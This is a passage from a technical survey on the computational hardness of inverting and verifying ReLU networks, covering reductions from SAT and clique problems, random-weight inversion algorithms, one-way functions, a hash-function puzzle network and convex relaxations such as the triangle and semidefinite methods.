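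Reachability probably has no such algorithm, even with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues show this by a reduction from Multicolored Clique. In that problem, each vertex of a graph has one of $k$ colours, and the task is to choose one vertex of each colour so that every two chosen vertices are joined by an edge. The network has only $k$ inputs, one per colour, however large the graph is. Each vertex is assigned its own number, and setting an input to that number selects the vertex. For each colour, a group of hidden units produces a narrow spike of height 1 at the number of every vertex of that colour. For each pair of colours, another group produces a spike whenever the two inputs add up to the sum of the numbers of two vertices of those colours that are joined by an edge.

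The vertex numbers are chosen so that all pairwise sums differ, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8. Suppose vertices 1 and 2 are red, vertices 4 and 8 are blue, and the only edge joins 2 and 4. The input $(2,4)$ scores 3, one for each vertex and one for the edge. The input $(1,4)$ scores 2, because no edge has the sum 5. If the vertices were numbered 1 to 4, the pairs $(1,4)$ and $(2,3)$ would both have the sum 5, so the network could not distinguish them by their sum. In general, the maximum score is $k+\binom k2$ if the required vertices exist and at least 1 less if they do not.

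Multicolored Clique is hard for W[1], the lowest of a series of classes whose hardest problems are believed to have no fixed-parameter algorithm. Reachability with one hidden layer is therefore W[1]-hard. Each further layer raises the level by one, so the problem with $\ell$ layers is W[$\ell-1$]-hard.

### Bounds on the exponent

Froese and colleagues also argue that listing all regions is essentially the best possible method, because reachability cannot be solved in $N^{o(d)}$ steps, where $N$ is the length of the input. This bound assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which was refuted in October 2026, after they wrote. Their W-hardness results still hold because they assume only that W[1]-hard problems have no fixed-parameter algorithm, which follows from ETH but does not imply it.

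The same thing happened to a sharper bound for image generators. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (Duman Keles and Hegde, 2023) assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which states that exhaustive search is nearly optimal for formulas with long clauses. More precisely, for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a clause length $k$ such that no algorithm solves $k$-SAT with $n$ variables in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps. The paper's reduction gives each variable one latent input and extends the two constructions of Lei and colleagues to longer clauses. Any method that inverts such networks in $2^{0.9n}$ steps would solve $k$-SAT equally fast for every $k$, contradicting SETH, so exact inversion takes about $2^n$ steps if SETH holds.

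SETH implies ETH, so the refutation of ETH also refutes SETH. The reduction is still correct, and inversion with $n$ latent inputs remains at least as hard as $k$-SAT with $n$ variables. The new SAT algorithms do not automatically speed up inversion, because the reduction only turns fast inversion algorithms into fast SAT algorithms. Inversion may well need $2^n$ steps, but SETH no longer supports that claim.

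### Approximate answers

Estimating a network's largest output within a constant factor, however large, is NP-hard, so the problem stays hard for a verifier that needs only a rough estimate. We could use such an estimate to decide whether the maximum is positive, which is the hard question for the cut network. Froese and colleagues extend this result to the Lipschitz constant, which measures how fast the output can change. If a hard network's output is never positive, passing it through one more ReLU makes it constant. The Lipschitz constant is then zero, which an approximation within any factor would detect.

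Proving hardness for approximation with additive error requires a stronger starting result. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than slightly over $\tfrac78$ of the clauses. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* applies this result to a width-4 network that counts false clauses. For a formula with $m$ clauses and any small $\eta>0$, it is NP-hard to tell whether the network's smallest output is 0 or at least $(\tfrac18-\eta)m$. An algorithm that estimates the smallest output with error less than half this gap, or roughly $m/16$, would distinguish the two cases. An output of about $m/8$ is easy to find, because a random assignment makes each clause of three different variables false with probability $\tfrac18$.

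The natural approximate version of inversion is to decide whether some output of the network is within a given distance of the target. Duman Keles and Hegde reduce two NP-complete graph problems, Half-Clique and Vertex Cover, to this problem with Euclidean distance. They stated the result as an exponential lower bound under ETH, but it establishes only NP-hardness. For distances based on odd powers, including the sum of absolute differences, they reduce from the problem of finding the lattice point closest to a given vector.

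Li, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *MixCon*, apply a result of this kind to privacy. In their setting, a phone computes the first few layers of a network and sends the hidden values to a server, which might try to reconstruct the user's data. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates network inversion within some constant factor unless NP = RP, where RP contains the problems that fast randomised algorithms solve with one-sided error. They conclude that hidden values that are close together protect the data, and train networks to produce such values. The theorem does not support this conclusion, because it shows that some networks and targets are hard to invert without connecting the difficulty to how close the hidden values are. The experimental effect was also modest. On artificial data, the attacker's mean squared error rose from 1.92 to 2.08, while the network's test accuracy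 fell from 91.5% to 88.0%.

A common measure of robustness is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, the distance from an input to the nearest one with a different label. According to Froese, Grillo and Skutella, Weng and colleagues showed in 2018 that robustness questions about a single output are hard even to approximate when depth is unlimited. The cut network gives a short proof for one hidden layer. Add an input $u$ and let the label change when $\varphi(x)+\sigma(u-R)$ exceeds 1, starting from the all-zero input. If a graph with $n$ vertices has a positive split, setting the coordinates of one group to 2 changes the label, and this perturbation has total size at most $2n$. If it has none, $\varphi$ is never positive, so $u$ must exceed $R+1$. Since we can choose $R$ as large as we like, approximating the smallest perturbation within any constant factor is NP-hard, even though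 a perturbation that changes the label always exists.

### Questions above NP

Wurm classifies questions about networks by their logical form. The computation of a ReLU network can be described by linear conditions joined with "and" and "or", so by a 1985 theorem of Sontag, the complexity of a property depends on how often "for some" and "for every" alternate in its definition. Properties that use only "for some" give problems in NP, and those that use only "for every" give problems in coNP. Properties that compare two inputs need not be harder than ordinary verification. For example, checking that a network is monotone means checking, for every pair of inputs where one is higher, that the higher input never gives a lower output. This problem is coNP-complete.

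Deciding whether a network has a backdoor trigger that works on all inputs does require an alternation. Such a trigger is a pattern, such as a small patch, that makes the network give the attacker's chosen label to every image containing it. Checking that a given patch works on every image is itself a verification problem, so the patch alone is not a short proof that a trigger exists. Wurm proves that deciding whether one exists is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, the class of problems of the form "for some $u$, for every $v$". Unless the hierarchy of such classes collapses, a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier is not enough to decide this.

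The hardness proof assumes that each part of the trigger takes one of finitely many values. With real values, an attacker could choose the midpoint between true and false, where the network treats both a variable and its negation as false. No truth assignment corresponds to that choice, so the proof fails.

Radiation, deliberate bit flips and analogue hardware can change a network's stored weights, so a developer may ask whether any weights within some tolerance, together with some permitted input, produce an unsafe output. This problem is difficult in a different way because the network multiplies unknowns by one another. For example, two units in a row with weights $a$ and $b$ turn an input of 1 into $ab$, so requiring an output of 1 imposes $ab=1$. Together with $b+b=a$, this forces $a=\sqrt2$ for positive weights. Since $\sqrt2$ cannot be written as a fraction, the usual kind of certificate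 is not available.

Wurm proves that the problem is ∃ℝ-complete when the weights can vary, even if each weight must stay within a narrow interval. The result holds even if every unit outputs its weighted sum unchanged, a case that takes polynomial time with fixed weights, so the hardness does not depend on nonlinear activations.

Counting bad inputs is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists, because the count shows whether there are any. Counting makes sense only for a finite set of inputs, such as the $2^n$ encodings in the narrow-network proof. In that proof, each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one zero of the network, so the number of zeros equals the number of satisfying assignments. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* concludes that this counting problem is complete for #P, the class of problems of counting valid certificates. Deciding whether more than half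 of the encodings give zero is complete for the related class PP. Both results hold at width 3. They do not extend to all real inputs, because the block that fills in missing digits can map several inputs to the same assignment.

Networks that run repeatedly, with each output becoming the next input, can be harder still, as when a neural controller steers a machine over many time steps. *Iterated Narrow Networks* studies the problem of deciding whether a width-4 network with four inputs and four outputs takes some starting point in a box to a target box within $T$ steps. The problem is NP-complete if $T$ is written in unary, as a string of $T$ marks, but NEXP-complete if $T$ is written in binary. NEXP is the class of problems whose certificates may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. A 100-digit binary number can stand for about $10^{30}$ steps, so a short input can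 describe a very long computation. No polynomial-time algorithm solves the binary version, whether or not P equals NP, because some problems in NEXP provably require more than polynomial time.

With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. The proof builds a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Two of the four numbers store the machine's state and tape, again in base 4 with the digits 1 and 3, and a third is working space. The fourth starts at 0 and rises permanently if the machine reads an invalid digit, so starting points that encode nothing cannot produce a false "yes". Reaching the target box then means that the machine halts, and Turing proved that halting is undecidable.

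## Are random, noisy or trained networks also hard to invert?

The hardness proofs concern worst-case networks, whose weights encode logical formulas. Networks with random weights can be much easier to invert. If each layer is sufficiently wider than the one before it and the whole output is known, a polynomial-time algorithm recovers the input with high probability.

### Solving one layer at a time

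If a layer has no biases and its weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero, any fixed nonzero input turns each unit on with probability $\tfrac12$. With $k$ inputs and $n$ outputs, about $n/2$ units are therefore on, and each gives one linear equation for the input. If $n$ is well above $2k$, there are at least $k$ equations, and $k$ random equations in $k$ unknowns have only one solution.

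Lei and colleagues assume at least 2.1 outputs per input and show that the chance of having too few equations falls exponentially as $k$ grows. More outputs help at moderate sizes. With 100 inputs and 210 outputs, fewer than 100 units are on in about 22% of draws. With 300 outputs, this happens less than once in a hundred million draws.

The same method inverts a deep network one layer at a time, starting from the output. Solving the last layer's equations gives the values of the hidden layer before it, which are the output of the next layer back. The algorithm repeats this step until it reaches the input, so inverting a network with $d$ layers means solving $d$ systems of linear equations. The method does not work on the networks in the NP-hardness proofs, which add many hidden values into one or two outputs.

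Daskalakis, Rohatgi and Zampetakis (2020) prove in *Constant-Expansion Suffices for Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors* that a layer with $k$ inputs needs at least $2k$ outputs to give every input its own output, whatever its weights. Suppose it has fewer. If the weight vectors do not span the input space, moving the input in some direction changes no output. Otherwise, $k$ of the weight vectors are independent, and some input $x$ makes all $k$ of their weighted sums equal $-1$. At most $k-1$ units remain, so some direction leaves all their sums unchanged. A small step from $x$ in that direction changes no output, because the first $k$ units stay off.

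A designer can reach the limit of $2k$ by outputting the positive and negative parts of each coordinate, but random weights need many more units to separate all inputs. Lei and colleagues state that 2.1 outputs per input are enough, but their proof covers only an input fixed before the weights are drawn. Xie (2026), in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, proves that a sharp threshold exists between 4 and 7 outputs per input, and numerical calculations put it near 6.7. Large layers below the threshold almost always have some input direction in which fewer than $k$ units are on, so someone who knows the weights can choose an input that the equations do not determine. The layerwise algorithm still works below the threshold for inputs chosen independently of the weights, such as random latent codes.

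Real images rarely match a generator's output exactly, so Lei and colleagues also give a version that tolerates noise. Suppose each observed output $y_j$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, and let $w_j$ be the weights of unit $j$. A linear program looks for an input $z$ and the smallest $\delta$ such that

$$|w_j\cdot z-y_j|\le\delta\;\text{ if } y_j>\varepsilon,\qquad\qquad w_j\cdot z\le y_j+\delta\;\text{ otherwise.}$$

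An observed output above $\varepsilon$ must come from a unit that is on. On these units, the recovered and true inputs both reproduce the observed outputs to within $\varepsilon$, so their weighted sums differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. If the weights turn any input difference of size $t$ into an output difference of at least $ct$, the recovered input is wrong by at most $2\varepsilon/c$. That error becomes the noise for the next layer back, and after $d$ layers the bound is $(2/c)^d\varepsilon$. With $c=1$, ten layers multiply the noise by up to 1,024.

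Lei and colleagues prove this bound for Gaussian weights when each layer is at least five times as wide as the previous one and the noise is small enough. They show that at least 45% of the outputs are clearly larger than the noise. This gives at least 2.25 equations per unknown, and the proof needs more than 2.

They also tested the method without noise on random networks with 250 hidden units and 600 outputs. It recovered the input in every run with up to 109 inputs, or about 2.3 hidden units per input. Gradient descent, the usual method in practice, failed in every run with 60 or more inputs.

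### Why gradient descent can work

Gradient descent starts from a guess and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For a network $G$ and a target $G(x^*)$, the error is

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\,\|G(x)-G(x^*)\|^2 .$$

This function is not convex, so the search could stop at a local minimum where the error is far from zero. Hand and Voroninski (2017), in *Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk*, prove that this rarely happens in random networks. They assume Gaussian weights, no biases, and at least $c\,n\log n$ units in each layer that follows one of width $n$, for some constant $c$. With high probability, every point outside two small regions then has a direction in which the error decreases. One region surrounds $x^*$ and the other surrounds a negative multiple of it, $-\rho_d x^*$.

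The proof replaces the random gradient with its average. For a single layer, the gradient depends on sums over the units that are on for both $x$ and $x^*$. With enough random units, each sum is close to its expected value, which depends only on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them. Hand and Voroninski require this to hold for all pairs of inputs at once and call it the Weight Distribution Condition. The gradient of the whole network is then close to an explicit formula, and they calculate where that formula is zero.

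The false solution at $-\rho_d x^*$ arises because the network's output for $-x^*$ points partly towards the target output. Opposite inputs activate entirely different units, so their outputs are at right angles after one layer. A second random layer shrinks the angle to about 71°, and further layers shrink it more. In a two-layer network, moving from the origin in the direction of $-x^*$ lowers the error until the distance is $\cos 71^\circ\approx0.32$ times the length of $x^*$, so $\rho_2\approx 0.32$. As the network gets deeper, $\rho_d$ approaches 1.

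An algorithm can escape this point by comparing the errors at $x$ and $-x$ before each step and continuing from the one with the smaller error. *A Provably Convergent Scheme for Compressive Sensing under Random Generative Priors* (2018) proves that gradient descent with a step of this kind reaches the true input, up to the noise level. The guarantee also covers a harder problem, in which the algorithm is given only a limited number of random linear combinations of the outputs.

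Daskalakis and colleagues removed the logarithmic factor, so each layer only has to be a constant times as wide as the previous one, where the constant depends on the depth. Proofs about all inputs usually check a finite grid of points and show that little changes between them. The weighted sum $w\cdot x$ changes quickly when $x$ moves along a long weight vector $w$, which seems to require a very fine grid. But most directions are nearly perpendicular to $w$, and the sum changes slowly along them. They therefore cover the space with regions whose shapes depend on the weights and which are thin only in the directions where the function changes quickly. This requires far fewer regions than a fine grid would.

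Generators used in practice often have layers narrower than the previous one. *Signal Recovery with Non-Expansive Generative Network Priors* (Cocola, 2022) allows this as long as every layer is sufficiently wide compared with the input. The Weight Distribution Condition then has to hold only for hidden values that the network can produce, which form a much smaller set than all possible vectors.

These guarantees have little bearing on networks of ordinary size. Cocola's convergence theorem requires the sums to stay within a constant divided by $d^{90}$ of their expected values, where $d$ is the number of layers. Even with two layers, $d^{90}$ is about $10^{27}$, so only enormous layers keep the sums that close. The theorems explain why gradient descent can succeed on a non-convex problem, but its success at realistic widths is an experimental finding.

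Hand and Voroninski defend the Gaussian assumption by citing evidence that the weights of trained networks look roughly Gaussian. But when Lei and colleagues tried to invert a trained generator of handwritten digits, with 20 inputs, 60 hidden units and 784 output pixels, gradient descent got stuck in almost every run. The layerwise linear programs usually recovered the inputs accurately. Each image had about 70 to 100 nonzero pixels, enough to determine the 60 hidden values. An algorithm can check whether an output provides enough independent equations, so this method can work even when the weights are not random. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) gives guarantees for non-random weights when few hidden values are nonzero.

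### Adding noise to a hard network

The weights in a hardness proof are chosen very precisely, and small errors might destroy the structure that makes the network hard to invert. Smoothed analysis tests this by letting an adversary choose any instance, adding a little random noise to each of its numbers, and averaging the running time over the noise. Spielman and Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice although it takes exponential time on some inputs.

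*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that verification stays hard when independent Gaussian noise is added to every weight and bias. The noise has standard deviation $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, however large the network is. The noisy values are then rounded to a fixed number of binary digits and clipped to lie between $-2$ and $2$. If some sound and complete verifier had polynomial expected running time on every network after this process, NP would be contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most complexity theorists consider this about as unlikely as P = NP.

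The proof starts from Håstad's theorem, with a gap of a tenth: either the formula is satisfiable, or every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. The inputs range from 0 to 1. A literal $\ell$ is either $x_i$ or $1-x_i$, and each clause gets four hidden units:

$$\tfrac23\sum_{j=1}^{3}\sigma\!\left(\ell_j-\tfrac12\right)\;-\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_1+\ell_2+\ell_3}{3}-\tfrac13\right).$$

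If $t$ literals are true, the first part is $t/3$ and the last unit subtracts any excess over $\tfrac13$, so a true clause scores $\tfrac13$ and a false one scores 0. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers the total, so fractional inputs give no advantage. For example, setting all inputs to $\tfrac12$ makes every clause score $-\tfrac16$.

For a formula with 600 clauses, the largest output is 200 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 180 if a tenth of the clauses must be false. The verifier must decide whether the output can exceed 190, which leaves a margin of 10 on each side. The noise changes thousands of weights, but by Soltanalian's bounds the combined effect of these changes on any output averages at most about 5.4. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most $e^{-m/8}$ for $m$ clauses, which is $e^{-75}$ here.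 A randomised algorithm could therefore build the network, add the noise itself and run the fast verifier to find out whether the formula is satisfiable.

The large gap is essential because the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of clauses. In an ordinary 3-SAT reduction, an unsatisfiable formula may have an assignment with only one false clause, which lowers this network's maximum by $\tfrac13$, and the noise would eventually exceed that difference. Soltanalian illustrated this by joining up to 128 copies of a small network. The noise level his bound allowed stayed near 0.0011 when every copy contributed to the gap, but fell to 0.0000085 when only one did.

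This is consistent with the results for random weights. The noise is tiny compared with the original weights and adds no new connections, so the network still encodes the formula. The random-weight theorems assume entirely random weights and a wide, visible output from an input chosen independently of those weights. Soltanalian's network has a single output, and the verifier must rule out every input in the box. Neither result covers a purely random network with one output.

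Random weights do not make every network easy to invert. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) proposes random networks with suitably chosen activations as candidates for collision-resistant functions, for which it is infeasible to find two different inputs with the same output.

### Networks that are hard to invert on typical outputs

NP-hardness says nothing about how often hard outputs occur. Cryptography needs functions that are hard to invert almost every time, and ReLU networks can compute any such function. A Boolean circuit combines bits with the operations AND, OR and NOT. For bits $a$ and $b$, ReLU units reproduce all three exactly:

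$$a\text{ AND }b=\sigma(a+b-1),\qquad a\text{ OR }b=\sigma(a+b)-\sigma(a+b-1),\qquad \text{NOT }a=1-a.$$

The next layer's weights and biases perform the subtractions, and a unit $\sigma(a)=a$ carries a bit forward until a later layer uses it. A circuit therefore becomes a network of polynomially larger size. Any polynomial-time computation on fixed-length inputs can be written as a polynomial-size circuit, and so as a ReLU network.

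A one-way function is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert it on typical outputs. The definition in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) requires that, given $f(s)$ for a random bit string $s$, every polynomial-time algorithm has a negligible chance of finding any string with the same output. Modern cryptography depends on such functions, but nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would imply P ≠ NP.

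If $f$ is one-way, turning it into a network is almost enough to make inversion hard, but a fractional input might produce an output that its corresponding bits don't. As in Sälzer and Lange's proof, we can prevent this by restricting the $n$ inputs to values between 0 and 1 and adding the output $\sum_i|x_i-\tfrac12|$, which equals $n/2$ only when every input is a bit. For a random bit string $s$, the target is $(f(s),\,n/2)$, and every preimage is a bit string that $f$ maps to $f(s)$. The network is therefore hard to invert on typical outputs, even though an input is known to exist.

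*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) uses a one-way function $f$ to show that restoring damaged images can be hard even with a good generator. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually removes it, using a network that estimates which small change would make the noisy image more probable. When restoring a damaged image, the goal is to sample from the images that match the surviving part. Gupta and colleagues construct data in which each item encodes a pair $(s,f(s))$. Generating an item is easy, because one can choose $s$ first and compute $f(s)$ from it. But if only the part encoding $f(s)$ survives, restoring the rest requires inverting $f$.

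It is difficult to show that a small network can model this data at every noise level, because at intermediate levels many pairs blur together and finding the right direction might itself be hard. Gupta and colleagues therefore encode each bit of $f(s)$ by drawing a random number from either a regular grid or the same grid shifted by half a step. Strong noise smooths out the grid, which makes the calculation simple, and under weak noise the network can round to the nearest valid value. A polynomial-size ReLU network is accurate enough in both cases, so generation is fast. If one-way functions exist, however, no polynomial-time algorithm restores this data with approximately the right probabilities.

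If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, restoring an image also takes time exponential in the number of measurements. Generating images until one matches the observation is then close to the best general method. The networks need not be very deep, since constant-depth circuits can compute many candidate one-way functions.

Some candidates rely on lattice problems. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that a quantum attack published in November 2026 slightly reduces long-term confidence in two lattice-based encryption standards but is far too slow to break them. The attack does not affect candidates based on other mathematics.

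### A hash function hidden in a network

The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle that gives a practical example of inverting such a network. Solvers received all the weights of a network with about 2,500 linear layers that outputs 0 for almost any text. Its designers chose integer weights by hand and built the network so that working backwards from a nonzero output would fail.

A student named Alex worked out that the last two layers compare 16 bytes with a stored value. For each byte $v$ and stored byte $r$, they compute

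$$\sigma(v-r-1)-2\sigma(v-r)+\sigma(v-r+1),$$

which is 1 if $v=r$ and 0 for any other integer. The final unit adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it turns on only if every byte matches. The remaining question was which text produces those bytes.

Alex converted the network into an integer linear program, with an extra variable for each unit recording whether it is on or off, but the solver did not finish. He then simplified the network by removing the many units that only copied a value, merging units with identical inputs, and dropping the ReLU wherever its input could never be negative. This shrank the program from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still did not finish.

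Next, Alex calculated the range of values each unit could take. Many ranges were as small as 0 to 1, so he could restate the problem as a logical formula with 200,000 variables. After a day, a SAT solver had reduced it to 20,000 variables and could go no further.

Alex made progress when he stopped treating the network as an arbitrary system of constraints. The layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, which suggested a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. He compared the network's hidden values with several common hash functions and found that they matched MD5. He could read the target hash from the biases. The puzzle's creators had hinted that the answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space, so a program could try pairs of words. Alex's first list of 10,000 words, which gives 100 million pairs, did not contain the answer, but a longer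 list did.

The clues reduced the possible inputs to a set small enough to search, so he did not have to invert MD5. Without them, he could not have found the input even with a complete description of what the network computed. The solver runs failed, as one would expect if MD5 is hard to invert, but their failure does not prove that it is.

### Networks trained to remember secret strings

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographic hash function, but it might still produce networks that are hard to search. To test this, researchers in a 2026 experiment trained small networks to give a high output for 16 secret bit strings and a low output for all others, then tried to recover the strings from the finished networks. The networks in the main comparison were small enough for the researchers to run them on all $2^{28}$ possible inputs, and this confirmed that at most about five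 other strings scored as high as the weakest secret.

The networks had one, two or three hidden layers and used ReLU or one of three other activations. In balanced training, half the examples were secrets and half were random strings. In hard-negative training, half were random strings and half were secrets with some bits randomly flipped, each labelled by whether it was still a secret. The networks learned from these near misses to reject strings that were almost secrets.

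The recovery methods included changing one or two bits at a time to raise the output, following gradients, and reading starting guesses directly from the weights. The table gives the average number of secrets that the best method recovered.

| Hidden layers | Balanced, ReLU | Balanced, all activations | Hard negatives, ReLU | Hard negatives, all activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 14.75–16.0 | 16.0 | 12.75–16.0 |
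| 2 | 14.5 | 13.75–16.0 | 4.25 | 0.25–4.25 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 9.5–14.5 | 2.0 | 0.25–2.0 |

Random guessing with the same computing budget would find about 0.3 secrets, so the search did little better than chance on several of the deeper networks. After balanced training, a nearly correct string tends to score higher than a random one, so a search can improve its guess bit by bit. Hard-negative training removes this advantage, which probably explains much of the search's failure. Networks with one hidden layer remained easy to invert after both kinds of training, perhaps because their weights resemble the strings more directly.

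The researchers also trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to read another network's weights and predict its secrets. For three-layer networks with 64-bit strings, its 16 best guesses contained 1.82 secrets on average, and its best 1,024 contained 3.28. Ordinary search methods found almost none, but a simpler method than the transformer, which flips bits in guesses read off the weights, found 1.68. On three-layer networks with 34-bit strings, the transformer did worse than the bit-flipping method, and both found fewer than 0.1 secrets on average.

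The experiment does not prove that these networks are hard to invert. Each search used about 2% of the computation needed to try every 28-bit string, and a better method might succeed. The secrets were also random, while the text that triggers bad behaviour in a language model has some structure that could guide a search. Developers usually have the training data too, which in this experiment would have revealed the secrets immediately. Still, nobody designed these networks to hide anything, and a common way of training a classifier made most of the available search methods fail.

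## How do convex relaxations make the problem tractable?

If a relaxation's bound falls short of the target, no input can reach that target. A failed search doesn't prove this, because it may have missed an input that does. The main relaxations differ in how they approximate a ReLU unit, which affects how tight their bounds are and how long they take to compute.

### A network with no solution

One small network is enough to compare the main constructions. Take the 3-SAT formula on three variables that contains all eight possible clauses. Each clause rules out one of the eight assignments, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The earlier construction with M-shaped gadgets turns it into a network, and if the inputs stay between $-1$ and $1$, two of the four units in each gadget never switch on. What remains is

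$$F(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\big(\sigma(x_i)+\sigma(-x_i)\big)\;-\sum_{s\in\{-1,1\}^3}\sigma(s\cdot x-2),$$

with six gadget units and eight clause units.

For an unsatisfiable formula with $n$ variables, the output of this construction never exceeds $n-1$. Here $n=3$, and the input $(1,1,0)$ attains the maximum of 2. The target 3 therefore has no preimage, and a relaxation proves this if its upper bound on the output is below 3.

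Interval bounds, the crude relaxation applied to the two-unit network at the start, take the least computation. They give each unit a separate range. The smallest possible weighted sum uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight, and the largest uses the opposite limits. Applying the ReLU to both sums gives the unit's range, which the next layer uses. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. In the example, every unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore 6, with all the gadget units at 1 and all the clause units at 0, although in the real network $\sigma(x_i)$ and $\sigma(-x_i)$ are never both positive.

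### The triangle relaxation

Let $t$ be the weighted sum entering a unit and $h=\max(0,t)$ its output, and suppose $t$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l\ge 0$, the unit is always on and $h=t$. If $u\le 0$, it is always off and $h=0$. Neither case needs any relaxation. If $l<0<u$, the graph of the unit consists of two line segments, from $(l,0)$ to $(0,0)$ and from there to $(u,u)$. A convex set that contains the graph must contain every average of these three points, and those averages fill a triangle. Its sides are

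$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge t,\qquad h\le\frac{u\,(t-l)}{u-l}.$$

The third side is the straight line between the two ends of the graph. The triangle is the smallest convex set containing the graph. Its error is largest at $t=0$, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows any value from 0 to $-lu/(u-l)$. For $l=-1$ and $u=1$, the largest error is $\tfrac12$.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, credit these inequalities to a 2017 paper by Ehlers. To relax a whole network, we treat every input and hidden output as an unknown. Each weighted sum is a linear expression in the unknowns of the previous layer, and each unit that could be on or off adds the three inequalities. These expressions and inequalities, together with the limits on the inputs and a linear output to maximise, form a linear program. Qin,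 Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, note that the program's size is proportional to the network's.

The linear program must first have values of $l$ and $u$ for every unit. Interval bounds provide them with little computation. To get narrower ranges, and therefore thinner triangles, a verifier can instead work through the layers in order and solve two smaller linear programs for each unit, one for the lower limit and one for the upper. Salman and colleagues note that this can require solving millions of linear programs for a practical network. Their experiments, which solved the layer-by-layer relaxation exactly for networks that classify small images, took more than 22 years of processor time.

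In the eight-clause network, the unit $\sigma(x_i)$ has $l=-1$ and $u=1$, and so does $\sigma(-x_i)$. Writing $a_i$ and $b_i$ for their relaxed outputs, the upper sides of the two triangles are

$$a_i\le\frac{1+x_i}{2},\qquad b_i\le\frac{1-x_i}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad a_i+b_i\le 1.$$

The linear program's maximum is at most 3, because the clause units are nonnegative and are only subtracted from the output. It reaches 3 at the origin, where every $x_i=0$. There, each $a_i$ and $b_i$ can be $\tfrac12$, and every clause unit has the weighted sum $-2$, so its relaxed output can be 0. The total is $3\cdot(\tfrac12+\tfrac12)-0=3$, while the real network outputs 0 at the same input.

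The relaxation drops the condition that each unit's output must be either 0 or its weighted sum. The value $\tfrac12$ at $t=0$ is neither of these, but it is allowed because it is the average of the unit's outputs at $-1$ and $1$. The gadget therefore gets the full score for being "true or false" even though $t=0$ represents neither.

The proof that the maximum is at most 3 only added up inequalities, so it needed no linear-programming solver. Several fast verifiers use this idea. They bound each unit's graph by one line above and one below, then substitute backwards from the output until only the inputs remain. Choosing $h\ge 0$ as the lower line for the clause units gives the bound of 3 directly. On other networks the bound depends on which lines are chosen, and the linear program can give a tighter one because it uses all three sides of each triangle.

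### The semidefinite relaxation

The triangle relaxation treats each unit separately. For a fixed input, the values it allows for one unit do not depend on the value chosen for another in the same layer. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, link the units to each other. They start from an exact description of the ReLU:

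$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge t,\qquad h^2=ht.$$

The equation means $h(h-t)=0$, so $h$ is either 0 or $t$, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. The limits $l\le t\le u$ can also be written as the quadratic inequality $(t-l)(t-u)\le 0$, or $t^2\le(l+u)t-lu$.

All the difficulty is now in the products. The next step is to give each product its own unknown, here $T$ for $t^2$, $M$ for $th$ and $H$ for $h^2$, and to arrange everything in a matrix:

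$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&t&h\\ t&T&M\\ h&M&H\end{pmatrix},\qquad h\ge 0,\quad h\ge t,\quad H=M,\quad T\le(l+u)t-lu.$$

These conditions are all linear in the entries of $P$. The new unknowns must also equal the products they stand for, which happens exactly when $P$ has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the first. The matrices of rank one do not form a convex set, so the relaxation replaces this condition with a weaker one, that $P$ is positive semidefinite, meaning that $w^{\top}Pw\ge 0$ for every vector $w$. If $P$ comes from an actual unit, with $v=(1,t,h)$, then $w^{\top}Pw=(w\cdot v)^2$, which is never negative, so the relaxation excludes no values the network can produce. The weaker condition implies $T\ge t^2$, but it allows $T$ to be larger than $t^2$.

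For a whole network, $v$ contains the number 1, all the inputs and all the hidden outputs. A weighted sum is linear in $v$, so its product with any output is linear in the entries of the matrix, and the same conditions apply to each unit. In deeper networks, the quadratic inequalities that limit the hidden values matter a great deal. When Raghunathan and colleagues left them out for the intermediate layers, the relaxation failed to certify more than 90% of their test images.

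The same technique handles output conditions that involve products. Qin and colleagues used it for a network that predicts the next state of a damped pendulum, whose energy should never increase. The energy depends on the square of the angular velocity, and replacing the squares with matrix entries makes the requirement linear.

### A geometric picture

A matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the dot products of some set of vectors. We can therefore replace the numbers 1, $t$ and $h$ by vectors $\vec e$, $\vec t$ and $\vec h$, where $\vec e$ has length 1. The number $t$ becomes $\vec e\cdot\vec t$, the component of $\vec t$ along $\vec e$, and $T$ becomes the squared length of $\vec t$. The relaxation lets the vectors point in different directions, whereas in a real network they all lie on one line.

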